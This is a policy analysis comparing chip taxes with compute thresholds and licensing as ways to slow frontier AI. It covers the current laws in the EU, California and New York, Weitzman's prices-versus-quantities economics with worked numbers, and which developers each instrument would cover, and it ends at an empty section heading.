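# Chip taxes compared with training-compute thresholds and licensing for slowing frontier AI

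## What a chip tax and a compute license each do

A chip tax and a compute license are two ways for a government to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Both target computing power, or compute, which every large AI model uses in large amounts. A chip tax is an excise (a tax on one kind of good) that a company pays when it makes, sells or imports an accelerator, a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Under a compute license, a developer needs the government's approval before training a model with more than a stated amount of computation. The tax makes compute more expensive for every buyer, and each buyer decides how much less to use. Licensing doesn't change the price, but has an official decide whether particular models can be trained.

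In December 2026, US law had no general tax on accelerators and did not require a license for large training runs. Some laws in the United States and Europe do use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. These laws target frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, and mostly require them to disclose information and test their models.

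### Accelerators, training and FLOP

The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Engineers rate a chip by how many operations it performs per second, and measure a job by the total number of operations it takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car has traveled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed. A legislature can scale a chip tax to a chip's FLOP per second, but a compute threshold is always a total number of FLOP.

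Training produces a model. The developer feeds it vast amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model, until its predictions improve. Pre-training on broad data comes first, then fine-tuning and reinforcement learning adapt the model to particular work. Training compute is the total number of operations that go into the model, although according to the same article there is no agreed standard for counting it, and most estimates cover only the final pre-training run. Developers also use a lot of compute on experiments and failed runs. R&D compute is the broader term for all the compute a developer uses to build models.

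Inference is running a trained model to answer requests. Each answer takes little computation, but hundreds of millions of people may use the model, and the total can exceed the computation used in training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites company estimates from around 2021 that put inference at 60 percent of Google's energy use for machine learning and 90 percent of the workload at Amazon's cloud business. A chip tax collected at the point of sale applies to inference as well as training, because nobody yet knows how the chip will be used, while a threshold on training compute doesn't cover inference.

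Suppose, for illustration, that an accelerator sustains 5 × 10^14 operations per second during training. A run of 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros, the threshold in California and New York law) then takes about 2.3 million chip-days, or 20,000 accelerators working for 116 days. The same cluster would pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 in under twelve days. If a 20 percent tax applies to accelerators that cost $30,000 each, the cluster's owner pays $120 million, whether the chips train a frontier model, run small experiments or serve a chatbot. Under a license with a threshold of 10^26, the owner pays no tax on the chips and needs permission only to start a training run above that threshold.

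The tax in this example has an ad valorem rate, which is a percentage of the price. A specific rate, which is a fixed sum per chip or per unit of performance, could raise the same amount on the day the law took effect, but the two would raise different amounts as soon as prices or chip speeds changed.

### From a chip design to a training run

Nvidia, which had over 90 percent of the market for data-center GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote, designs accelerators and sends the designs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The processor is then packaged with stacks of fast memory into a single unit, which the manufacturer tests. This is the earliest point at which a finished accelerator could be taxed, but taxing it here would be awkward for the US because most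 of the work happens abroad.

Server makers then mount the accelerators in machines, eight to a box in one common Nvidia design, and ship them to data centers. The border is an obvious place for an importing country to collect the tax because importers already have to declare what they bring in, though the accelerator may arrive loose or inside a finished server. The first domestic sale is another possible collection point. Once the chip is running in a data center, its use no longer corresponds to sales. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing time to many customers, so several AI developers may use the same accelerator in a month without a change of owner.

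A license applies at this later stage, when a developer that owns or rents a data center plans a training run. The regulator has to learn how many operations the run will take. The law can require approval before training starts, or only before the finished model goes on sale. Under the second rule, a company could train a model and use it internally without approval. Sastry and colleagues also describe proposals to require a license for access to a large amount of compute. A cloud company would then presumably have to check a customer's license before renting out a big cluster.

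### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Sastry and eighteen co-authors, from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, contrast physical goods with information. Data, algorithms and trained models are files that anyone can copy at almost no cost once they are published. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Accelerators are physical goods, and the paper attributes four properties to them that a tax and a license rely on to different degrees.

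Frontier training can be detected because it takes thousands of chips in one place, with the power and cooling to run them. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can see the buildings, and their owners need permits and grid connections. But outside observers can't tell from the building what a data center is running, and a determined owner might build underground. A licensing agency would therefore depend on developers and cloud companies to report their workloads, which raises privacy and trade secrecy problems that a tax on hardware largely avoids.

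Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it (excludability), and a chip busy with one job cannot do another. These properties make a license enforceable. A cloud company can cut off a customer who lacks approval, but nobody can withdraw an algorithm that thousands of people have downloaded.

Compute can also be measured, and the paper distinguishes two ways of doing so. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, which is nearly all a tax requires. A threshold requires the number of operations used to train a particular model, and methods for measuring that were not fully standardized when the paper was published.

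The last property is a concentrated supply chain. Besides the near-monopolies of Nvidia and ASML, TSMC held about 90 percent of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, with Samsung making the rest. New suppliers find it hard to enter, and existing ones cannot expand quickly. A chip tax would therefore have few taxpayers, and shipments would be hard to hide. A licensing agency benefits more from concentration further down the chain, among cloud companies and frontier developers. Sastry and colleagues warn that market shares can shift, and their figures are already several years old.

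Both policies depend on a link between compute and what AI can do. The case for that link rests on scaling laws, the observation that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers add training compute, data and parameters. Practical abilities improve less smoothly, sometimes in jumps. Algorithms also keep getting more efficient, so the same number of FLOP yields more capability each year. For these reasons, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends treating a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and pairing it with a way to update the number. A government that uses the threshold as the limit itself goes beyond this recommendation.

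### What a threshold can require

A threshold has no effect until a law attaches a duty to it, and the duties vary enormously in weight.

Notification is the lightest requirement. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The procedure does not require the developer to stop training while it waits for a reply (European Commission, *Article 52*). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a similar requirement at 10^26 operations, under which companies had to notify the government of training plans and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

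A law can also require publication and regular reports. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of these models must publish a transparency report by the time they release a model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not require anyone to obtain approval. It succeeded a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

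Evaluation and mitigation requirements are more demanding, because the developer has to act on the model as well as describe it. *Article 55*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires developers above the EU threshold to test their models adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers let the Commission intervene, but they don't require developers to get consent before proceeding.

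New York's RAISE Act comes closest to a license in form. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. It also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. But according to the bill text from the New York State Senate, the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact people. The section gives the regulator no grounds for rejecting a complete statement, so the requirement is registration rather than licensing. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid share of costs. The daily penalties add up to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue at which the duty begins.

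Under a true license, the agency can refuse permission. Critics cited by Sastry and colleagues say licensing would raise barriers to new competitors, centralize power and invite regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies gain influence over the regulator. The strictest rule is a cap, which forbids all training runs above the threshold.

Only a license or a cap can stop a training run before it starts, which is the distinction that matters for slowing frontier AI. The milder duties take up some staff time and may make developers more careful, but a company that files its reports can still train as large a model as it can afford.

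### The law in December 2026

| Measure | Compute threshold | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports | Applies since August 2, 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Published framework and transparency reports; incident reports | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
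| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Similar to California, with faster incident reports and registration | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US federal frontier AI bills | Not yet law | Evaluations; government power to block dangerous models | Proposed |
| General US excise on accelerators | None | None | Does not exist |

The EU dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills, one of which would create a full licensing regime that requires approval before release.

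*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026) lists options for local, state and federal governments, but only two of the 34 are chip taxes: a tax on computer equipment, and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. A 2026 tariff on semiconductors is an example of the second. Neither option is an excise on every accelerator that a company makes, sells or imports. Ramzanali's aims include raising revenue, making data centers pay for the costs they impose on communities, and discouraging speculative investment. An excise meant to slow frontier AI would be a regulatory tax, whose main purpose is to control an activity, and its sponsors would have to judge it by how much development it prevented.

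A legislator choosing between the instruments has to settle a series of questions, roughly in this order:

- Should the government set the price of compute and let developers choose the quantity, or set the quantity directly?
- Which developers should the rule cover, and should it spare inference, universities and small companies?
- Who pays or reports, and how does the government check?
- What happens when a developer splits its training across sites, stages or related companies? An aggregation rule adds the pieces together before comparing them with the threshold.
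- How should the tax rate or the threshold change as chips and algorithms improve?
- What happened when governments used taxes to restrict other activities?
- Would the measure survive a challenge in US courts, and a change of government?
- Which version can find the votes?
- Could a government combine the two, perhaps with tradable permits, which are transferable rights to use part of a capped amount of compute?
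- Which instrument suits a government that wants a modest slowdown, and which suits one that wants to stop the largest runs?

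## Choosing between a price and a limit

Legislators can reduce the computation that goes into frontier AI by raising its price with a tax or by limiting its amount, either with a flat cap or with licenses that officials grant sparingly. If the government knew what every unit of compute was worth to developers, it could get the same result either way, because for any limit it could set a tax that led developers to use the same amount. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out which instrument does better when the government has to guess that value.

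### How uncertainty separates a tax from a limit

Weitzman's model concerns a good that firms supply at a cost and that benefits the public. He applies it to pollution by treating clean air as the good. Here the good is slowing, meaning the amount of compute that developers hold back from frontier AI in a year. They give up the models and revenue it would have brought them, and the public avoids some harm or has longer to prepare. A tax on compute acts as a price for slowing, since a developer saves the tax on every unit it doesn't use.

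The government has to set the tax or the limit before it knows the cost. Developers then learn what compute is really worth to them, perhaps because a new training method makes it more productive. Under a limit they hold back the same amount regardless. Under a tax they hold back less when slowing turns out to be expensive, and more when it turns out to be cheap. That lowers the average cost, but the government no longer knows how much slowing it will get. The formula weighs the saving against the unpredictability:

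Δ = σ²(B'' + C'') / (2C''²)

Δ is the expected net benefit of the best tax minus the expected net benefit of the best limit. The other terms are:

- C'', the slope of marginal cost: how much more each unit of slowing costs than the one before. It is positive, because developers give up their least valuable computing first.
- B'', the slope of marginal benefit: how the public value of a further unit changes as slowing increases. It is negative, because the first units held back prevent the most harm.
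- σ², the variance of the cost shock: the average squared error in the government's estimate of marginal cost.

The tax is better when Δ is positive, which happens when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit. A larger σ² increases the magnitude of Δ but doesn't change its sign. After a cost shock of size α, developers under a tax change the amount they hold back by α/C''. On average, these changes save developers σ²/(2C'') and cost the public σ²|B''|/(2C''²). Δ is the developers' saving minus the public's cost.

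### Two worked cases

Suppose that developers would use 150 units of compute a year without any rule, where one unit is 10^26 FLOP, and that the government wants them to use 100. It expects the marginal cost of slowing to rise by $1 million with each unit held back, so the fiftieth unit costs developers $50 million. It can therefore impose a limit of 100 units or a tax of $50 million per unit. For comparison, renting the accelerator in the earlier example at $2 an hour would cost about $110 million for one unit of compute.

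The government's cost estimate is equally likely to be $20 million per unit too low or too high, so σ² is 400. Under the tax, developers use 120 units if compute is more valuable than expected and 80 if it is less valuable. Under the limit, they use 100 either way.

| | Smoothly rising harm | Harm rising sharply near the target |
|---|---|---|
| C'' ($ million per unit, per unit) | 1 | 1 |
| B'' ($ million per unit, per unit) | −0.25 | −2.5 |
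| σ² | 400 | 400 |
| Δ | 400 × 0.75 / 2 = +$150 million | 400 × (−1.5) / 2 = −$300 million |
| Better instrument | Tax | Limit |

In the year with valuable compute, for example, the extra 20 units are worth an average of $60 million each to developers, or $1.2 billion in total. They do $1.05 billion of damage if harm rises smoothly, which leaves society $150 million better off, and $1.5 billion if harm rises sharply, which leaves it $300 million worse off.

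Both cases assume that surprises about cost are unrelated to surprises about harm. Weitzman shows that a limit does better relative to a tax when the two rise together, and with AI they probably would. A better training method makes compute more valuable to developers and the resulting models more capable, so under a tax developers would buy the most compute when it was most dangerous. If each $20 million rise in compute's value came with a $10 million rise in the harm per unit, Δ in the smooth case would fall from +$150 million to −$50 million.

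He also finds that a tax does better with many firms whose costs move independently, because the firms that can cut back at the lowest cost make more of the cuts. This advantage is larger for a tax on all chip buyers than for a tax on a handful of frontier developers with similar technology. But if marginal cost is nearly flat, a small mistake in the tax rate causes a large change in quantity.

### Sudden and gradual risks

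Felipe Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, applies the same reasoning to particular dangers. He thinks caps suit the risk that an AI system escapes human control or helps someone carry out a catastrophic attack, because such a system does little damage below some level of capability and enormous damage above it. He prefers taxes for unemployment and other social harms, which grow more steadily with the amount of AI. He also points out that a tax is an indirect way to prevent training runs above 10^27 FLOP. A low rate might change little, and a very high one would remove the flexibility that makes a tax attractive.

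The formula above treats the curves near the target as straight lines, so it understates the case for a cap when the risk is sudden. Suppose instead that using more than 110 units causes $10 billion of harm all at once. Under the $50 million tax, developers use 120 units half the time, so the expected harm is $5 billion. The tax's flexibility saves developers an average of only $200 million.

This example assumes that the government knows where the danger begins. If the $10 billion loss is equally likely to occur at any point between 50 and 250 units, each additional unit in that range has a 1 in 200 chance of causing it. The expected harm is then a constant $50 million per unit, so marginal benefit is flat and the tax outperforms the limit by the full $200 million. A catastrophe at an unknown point can therefore be equivalent, on average, to a gradual harm. Calero's answer is to limit how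 fast capability grows, so that tests can detect a dangerous ability as it emerges. Another answer is that some losses are too great to average in this way. Weitzman thought planners who were unsure of the slopes would often choose quantities to avoid very bad mistakes.

A cap that proves too tight could do severe economic damage, as Calero acknowledges, whereas under a tax companies know the most they will have to pay per unit. He also notes that a tax normally leaves compute with the users who value it most, which is efficient unless those users are doing the most dangerous work. An AI company racing to automate its own research may be such a user.

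### Chips, training runs or R&D compute

Accelerators are the broadest target. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025 across research, training and inference. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems and other work, so most of the compute that a chip tax would make more expensive was outside frontier laboratories, although the laboratories' share was growing.

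Some proposals would tax the use of finished models instead. In 2023 the writer Brian Slesinsky suggested a small tax on each API call, a request that a program sends to a model. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, replied that this would make AI more dangerous. A fixed charge per call encourages developers to get as much as possible out of each call by training the most powerful model they can. He would tax training runs, with the tax rising faster than the size of the run. For example, if the tax grew with the square of training compute and was $10 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP, it would be $1 billion for a run of 10^27, ten times as much per FLOP. This would give developers a reason to build smaller models and use them freely. Mowshowitz also expects large training runs to be easier to find and tax than scattered use of models, although he thinks a tax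 on GPUs would help track the hardware.

His argument is about danger from powerful models, but for job losses, the use of a model matters more than its training. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) favors a tax on tokens, the pieces of text a model produces. If a more efficient model produces the same 1,000 tokens with half the computation, the FLOP tax on them falls by half, though the model displaces as much human work as before.

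A rule on training runs also leaves most of a developer's research unrestricted. Calero puts the final training run at about a tenth of R&D compute. The rest goes to work such as running experiments and generating training data, where companies find the algorithms that improve the next model. Suppose a developer has 10^27 FLOP for R&D and would use 10^26 of it in the final run. If the law halves that run, the developer can use the freed compute to run about 6 percent more experiments. Calero therefore recommends restricting R&D compute as a whole, with a cap on single runs as a backstop. He acknowledges that a cap on runs would slow research somewhat, because some methods work only at large scale.

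Calero cautions that the one-tenth figure comes from one estimate for a single company in a single year, supported by some evidence from smaller Chinese companies, and that the share may change. The estimate is for OpenAI in 2024, when about $500 million of roughly $5 billion in R&D compute spending went to final runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared it with documents that two Chinese developers published before their stock listings, and put the share at 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai. Final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Even if final runs used a quarter of R&D compute, a rule on them would not cover the other three-quarters.

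Interest in R&D compute grew during 2026 as people inside the industry began to call for a slower pace. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make a slower pace possible. In September Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI developers "must slow the pace" of improvement. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to improving capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration driven by AI doing AI research) by a year, which they consider most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. A cap on the share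 would also let a company that doubles its chips double its research compute, which a cap on the amount would prevent.

Deciding what counts as R&D is difficult because generating data, testing a product and studying safety can all improve the next model. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work than let real capability research go uncounted. They note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does. A chip tax doesn't require a definition of R&D, and a training threshold requires a narrower definition.

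A government could also limit something other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but observes that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A developer could therefore greatly improve a model's coding or scientific reasoning without changing its measured loss.

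### Is a FLOP like a ton of carbon?

The best-known use of this theory is in climate policy, where it supports a tax. Newell and Pizer found in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* that a price on greenhouse gases produces several times the expected net benefit of a quantity limit. Warming depends on the stock of gas built up over decades. One year's emissions change that stock only slightly, so the marginal benefit of cutting them is almost flat.

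The climate result does not automatically carry over to AI. AI research also builds up a stock, since each experiment adds to what developers know, but this stock grows much faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about fourfold a year through 2025. At that rate, each year's computation is three times as large as that of all earlier years combined, so a single year's excess can matter a great deal.

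A ton of carbon does the same harm wherever it comes from. Calero doubts that this is true of a FLOP, which may do more harm in frontier research than in a startup. The order in which developers reach a capability also matters. Denain and Wu explain that the first developer shows the capability is possible, and competitors can then copy the approach for a fraction of the original cost. Epoch AI expects abilities that appear at the frontier to be widely available in less than a year. The leader's use of 10^26 FLOP may therefore give everyone the capability sooner, while a follower's use of the same amount adds another model with a capability that already exists.

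How much this matters depends on the risk. The first developer is the main concern if the worry is that someone will lose control of an unprecedented system, but if the worry is criminal misuse, the tenth developer may do more harm than the first by releasing its model without safeguards. Calero warns that caps on each company would restrain only the leaders and let others catch up, which makes some risks worse.

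A flat tax per FLOP charges the leader and the follower the same rate. A threshold, or a tax rate that rises with the size of a run, comes closer to accounting for the leader's extra harm, but only roughly because, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out, some models trained with a lot of compute pose little risk and some trained with less pose a good deal. Unequal harm also weakens the case for letting companies trade compute allowances, since a startup's unused allowance could be used for a frontier run. Williams, in *Prices vs Quantities vs Tradable Quantities*, shows that fixed limits can work better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes.

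Weitzman (2019) extends the original formula to several jurisdictions that affect one another, and finds that each one, acting alone, should still choose by comparing its own slopes. This result assumes that their uncertainties are independent, but in AI they are linked, because a newly published training method can raise the value of compute in the United States and China at the same time.

### The objection to taxing an input

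Many economists think a compute tax is a mistake, whatever the rate. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government raising revenue should keep production efficient by taxing what people finally consume, not the goods businesses use to produce other goods. Brian Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) applies this to computing. Drug companies, weather forecasters and banks looking for fraud all buy compute, so a tax would raise the cost of everything they make with it. Albrecht also argues that when capital, such as chips and data centers, can easily move or replace labor, workers bear much of the burden of taxing it through lower wages.

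Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, reach a similar conclusion about revenue. As long as people remain the main consumers of the economy's output, they would tax AI services sold to consumers and exempt business use. They give compute taxes a larger role only in a later economy where autonomous AI systems use much of the output for their own purposes.

The reply to this objection is that a regulatory tax is meant to reduce use of the input. Korinek and Lockwood explicitly set aside taxes meant to steer behavior or to charge developers for existential risk, and they list taxing harmful side effects among the accepted lessons of tax theory. Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a tax can force companies to bear costs they now impose on others. Albrecht agrees that a compute tax would slow automation but questions the harm it is supposed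 to correct. Companies learn from one another's AI work and build on it, which might justify a subsidy, and he worries that both sides can assert whatever side effects suit them. The efficiency theorem can't resolve that disagreement, which is about how dangerous frontier AI is and how much the rest of the economy gains from it.

The objection is still a good reason to choose the target carefully. When a chip tax discourages a drug company from running a simulation, society loses the simulation and frontier AI barely slows. A limit on the same broad pool of compute would have the same fault, and would raise no revenue unless the government sold the allowances. The economists' argument therefore supports narrowing the target more clearly than it supports choosing a limit over a tax.

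### What happens when the limit ends

A temporary limit may delay AI progress by less than its own length. While developers wait, chipmakers improve their products and researchers find better algorithms. When the limit ends, developers can use all these improvements at once, and progress is faster for a while than it would have been without the limit. Calero calls this unused potential an overhang, and his example is the six-month pause on large training runs that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. If the faster progress comes just as AI nears a dangerous level, society could have less time to prepare at that stage than if there had been no limit. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) also distinguishes between a pause followed by a restart in a worse position and a policy that controls the speed throughout.

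A limit that rises over time has an advantage over a fixed one because it leaves a smaller gap between the training runs developers can afford and the runs the law allows. Suppose the largest affordable run starts at 10^26 FLOP and grows fourfold a year. If the law freezes runs at 10^26 FLOP, a developer could afford a run twice the limit after six months and sixteen times the limit after two years. If the limit doubles every year, the gap after two years is only fourfold. A smaller gap makes the rule easier to enforce, because fewer companies and countries can cheaply exceed it and they gain less by doing so.

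A tax relieves some of this pressure without an amendment, because developers can pay it and use more compute as compute becomes more valuable. But this also means the tax slows them less each year unless the government raises the rate.

The rebound could also be smaller than these figures imply. Calero notes that a restriction lasting several years would reduce demand for chips, and chipmakers improve partly by making chips in volume. A chip tax lowers that demand directly, so fewer accelerators are available when it ends. Under a cap on training runs, companies can keep buying chips for inference and experiments, then use them for training as soon as the cap is lifted.

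## Deciding which developers are covered

A law meant to slow frontier AI can burden companies that are nowhere near the frontier, or it can miss developers that are. The main problem with a flat chip tax is that it burdens too many companies, because every buyer of accelerators pays it. A compute threshold applies to far fewer companies, but it works only if training compute is a good indicator of which developers matter.

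### Who would bear a chip tax

The company that buys an accelerator is often not the one that uses it. Epoch AI estimates that five operators of very large data centers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google held about a quarter of the world total, mostly in TPUs it designed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies held just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, CoreWeave, the largest AI-focused cloud company, held roughly 4 percent, and the developer xAI held roughly 3 percent. That leaves about 17 percent for smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, and other firms. Epoch AI doesn't list universities separately.

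OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware because they rent from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use as well as ownership. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. The last column below shows each figure as a share of the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were operating worldwide.

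| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 | | 38% |
| Everyone else | 9.87 | | 62% |

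If a chip tax fell on users in these proportions, and cloud companies passed all of it on, the five developers would pay about $38 of every $100. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. If the other four did the same, about $19 would fall on frontier R&D. Final training runs use a tenth to a quarter of R&D compute, so they would account for $2 to $5 of that.

These figures are rough. Epoch's world total assumes that chips are in use about three months after they are sold. If the delay is six months, the total falls to about 12 million and the five developers' share rises to 51 percent. Frontier developers' share could also grow quickly. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share reaches 40 percent in two and a half years and about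 80 percent within five, when a chip tax would target frontier developers much more precisely.

A chip tax applies to new sales. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026. Of that, $60.1 billion came from the largest data-center operators and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing. A 20 percent tax on all of this revenue would have raised $21.5 billion if sales had not changed. A US tax would raise less, since some of these chips go straight to other countries. The share that frontier developers would bear can't be determined from Nvidia's categories, because both include cloud companies that rent chips to them.

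### How many models exceed the thresholds

Nobody has published a complete count of the models above either threshold. Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries from 12 developers, but it includes nothing released after mid-2025. Epoch could not rule out another 22 models. Only two on the list are above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose estimate Epoch labels speculative. Many developers don't disclose their training compute, so Epoch infers it for some models from their test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

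The lower threshold already covers companies that few people would call frontier developers. The 12 companies it covers include the oil company Aramco, whose model is estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Inflection, whose two models are at about 10^25 FLOP.

The number of models above the thresholds will grow quickly if the thresholds stay where they are. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the total compute developers would use for training each year, then divided it among models of different sizes based on past patterns. They forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 (both 90 percent intervals). They also expect the number of models added above these thresholds to rise each year.

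Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run from investment, hardware prices and training time, then estimates how many other models will come close to it. Its median forecast is about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. By 2030 the median is 235, and the scenarios range from 61 to 528. Epoch counts only publicly known models that meet its test of notability. It also counts versions built on the same pre-training run as one model, so a law that treated each version separately would cover more.

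A threshold can instead be set relative to the largest training run so far. If it covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The number stays nearly flat because the threshold rises as fast as the training compute of models near the frontier. After Grok-3, this threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and six models on Epoch's list have estimated training compute at or above that.

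An agency could plan its staffing far more easily around 15 models a year than around a number that might be 50 or 150. But under a relative threshold, a developer can't tell whether it is covered unless it knows how much compute its largest competitor used, which is usually secret. The regulator would have to collect these figures and regularly announce a new threshold. A relative threshold also can't cap training compute, because the largest run is always above it. It can be used to decide who needs a license, but the government must decide separately how much compute to allow.

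### Does compute identify the right models?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute as a first filter in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A regulator can estimate it before training begins, calculate it cheaply, and check it against a cloud company's records without learning the developer's methods. Since compute is expensive, a threshold also leaves out small developers. Heim and Koessler accept that tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to risk. But those tests require a finished model, so they come too late to decide whom the regulator should watch. They would use compute to choose which models to examine, and the results of the examination to decide what the developer must do. Precautionary restrictions could start at the threshold, as long as the regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary.

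Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI developer Cohere, disagreed in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number. The laboratory made the same case to policymakers. Small recent models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and scaling laws are poor predictors of the particular abilities that worry regulators. Developers also improve models with techniques that add little to training compute, such as letting a model work longer on each answer. If governments do use thresholds, Hooker recommends updating them as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

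Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker identifies some real difficulties but misjudges what a threshold is for. A threshold can be a crude filter if an examination follows. A wrong inclusion then leads to some paperwork and testing, and other laws may deal with some of the dangerous small models the threshold misses.

Later developments have supported Hooker's doubts about how well compute tracks ability. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total, though they cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. According to Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, machine-generated data and distillation, in which one model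 learns from the output of another. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so they would fall below the California and New York threshold.

None of this provides a better measure that is available before training starts, so Heim and Koessler's argument for a filter still holds. The argument gives much less support to a license that officials grant sparingly. Under such a license, officials may refuse a developer that crosses the threshold, so a company included by mistake can lose its model, and a frontier developer left out by mistake is not slowed at all.

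### Covering companies instead of models

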